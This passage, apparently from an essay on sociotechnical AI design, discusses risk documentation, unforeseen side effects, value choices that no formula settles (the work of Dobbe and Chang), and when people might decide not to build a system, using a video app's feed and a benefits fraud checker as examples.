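A sceptic could fairly call all this paperwork, since TikTok produced a long risk assessment and the Commission still thinks it missed the main risk. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counted November's finding as the fifth against TikTok and noted that none had yet had far-reaching consequences (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026). TikTok also gave a single rating to a category that includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, so it is hard to tell how much repeated videos contributed to that rating.

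Documentation can be more useful if it commits a company to a specific action, such as returning to the old feed if the average rating falls by half a point, instead of saying "We monitor satisfaction", which allows any result. The commitment constrains the company only if it chose the number before seeing the data and an outsider can check it. The company may still break its promise, so the document helps most when its readers have some power to enforce it.

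Another objection is that nobody can foresee side effects. Gilbert and colleagues agree, calling exo-feedback "fundamentally unavoidable in practice", so they want designers to keep revising the document after launch. Monitoring can make up for a lack of foresight only if someone can notice an effect and undo it. The video app's team can restore the old feed within a day of seeing ratings fall. But if creators have spent a year and their savings learning to make videos like B, restoring the feed won't bring back what they used to make. Launching in one small market first would limit such damage, including kinds nobody predicted.

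The analyst's model is also a simplification. An analyst who uses ratings to judge the video app assumes that viewers judge their own evenings well, but viewers may give high marks to documentaries they feel they ought to enjoy. An analyst can show that a harmful gap exists by finding one omitted consequence that would change the best action and giving a reason to care about it, but can't show that no such gap exists without having considered every consequence that matters. A finding of no harmful gap should therefore be less persuasive than a finding of one. It helps to use several measures with different weaknesses, such as ratings, next-day surveys, and whether people who lose the app for a month want it back. If these measures disagree, the company may not have decided what it means by a good evening.

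### Choices that no formula settles

The video app's team couldn't learn from more data that 1.5 is the right weight for ratings. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish two situations that look alike to a designer. Either people agree on a standard that the system has yet to learn, or there is no agreed standard for it to learn.

Dobbe and colleagues explain the disagreement about such cases with the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes its grains one at a time. Some philosophers think an exact number exists, even if nobody knows it. Researchers who think about human values in this way try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Others think that the world contains no such boundary and that values can't all be measured on one scale. They tend to favour refusal, meaning they reject a system's specification as unsuitable. A third group thinks each community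 decides what counts as a heap, and AI researchers with a similar view look for shared definitions of things like fairness. Dobbe and colleagues find all three approaches incomplete, because behaviour can be hard to observe without surveillance, refusal alone may not lead to anything better, and a shared definition often postpones the argument.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice "hard" when neither option is better and they aren't equal either, yet it may matter a great deal which one people pick. Suppose a benefits system has two settings. The strict one stops 1,000 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones, while the lenient one stops 600 and 20. The strict setting therefore stops 400 more fraudulent claims but leaves 80 more honest claimants without money. Whoever chooses it has accepted one wronged claimant for every five extra fraudulent claims it stops, whether or not anybody discussed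 that rate. Better data would make the counts more accurate but wouldn't show whether the rate is acceptable.

Chang had a single decision-maker in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political. They want developers to make it together with the people affected, and to leave room for dissent, by which they mean feedback that challenges the specification itself. A claimant who writes "a missed appointment isn't fraud" is dissenting, while one who writes "I did attend the appointment" is asking the office to correct a fact. A form with only a box for the appointment date leaves no room for the dissent. If such discussions don't end in agreement, someone will still have to decide.

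The decision may be not to build the system. The case for this is strongest when people can't leave, when the system's own metric is the only way to measure the goal, and when a shutdown wouldn't undo the harm. Refusal can also be partial. The video app could keep suggesting videos but wait for the viewer to press play, much as the Commission wants from Meta. But not building something leaves the present arrangement in place, which also has faults. Officials who check benefit claims by hand make mistakes and have targets to meet too, so an analyst should ask the same questions about them before recommending that they keep the job.
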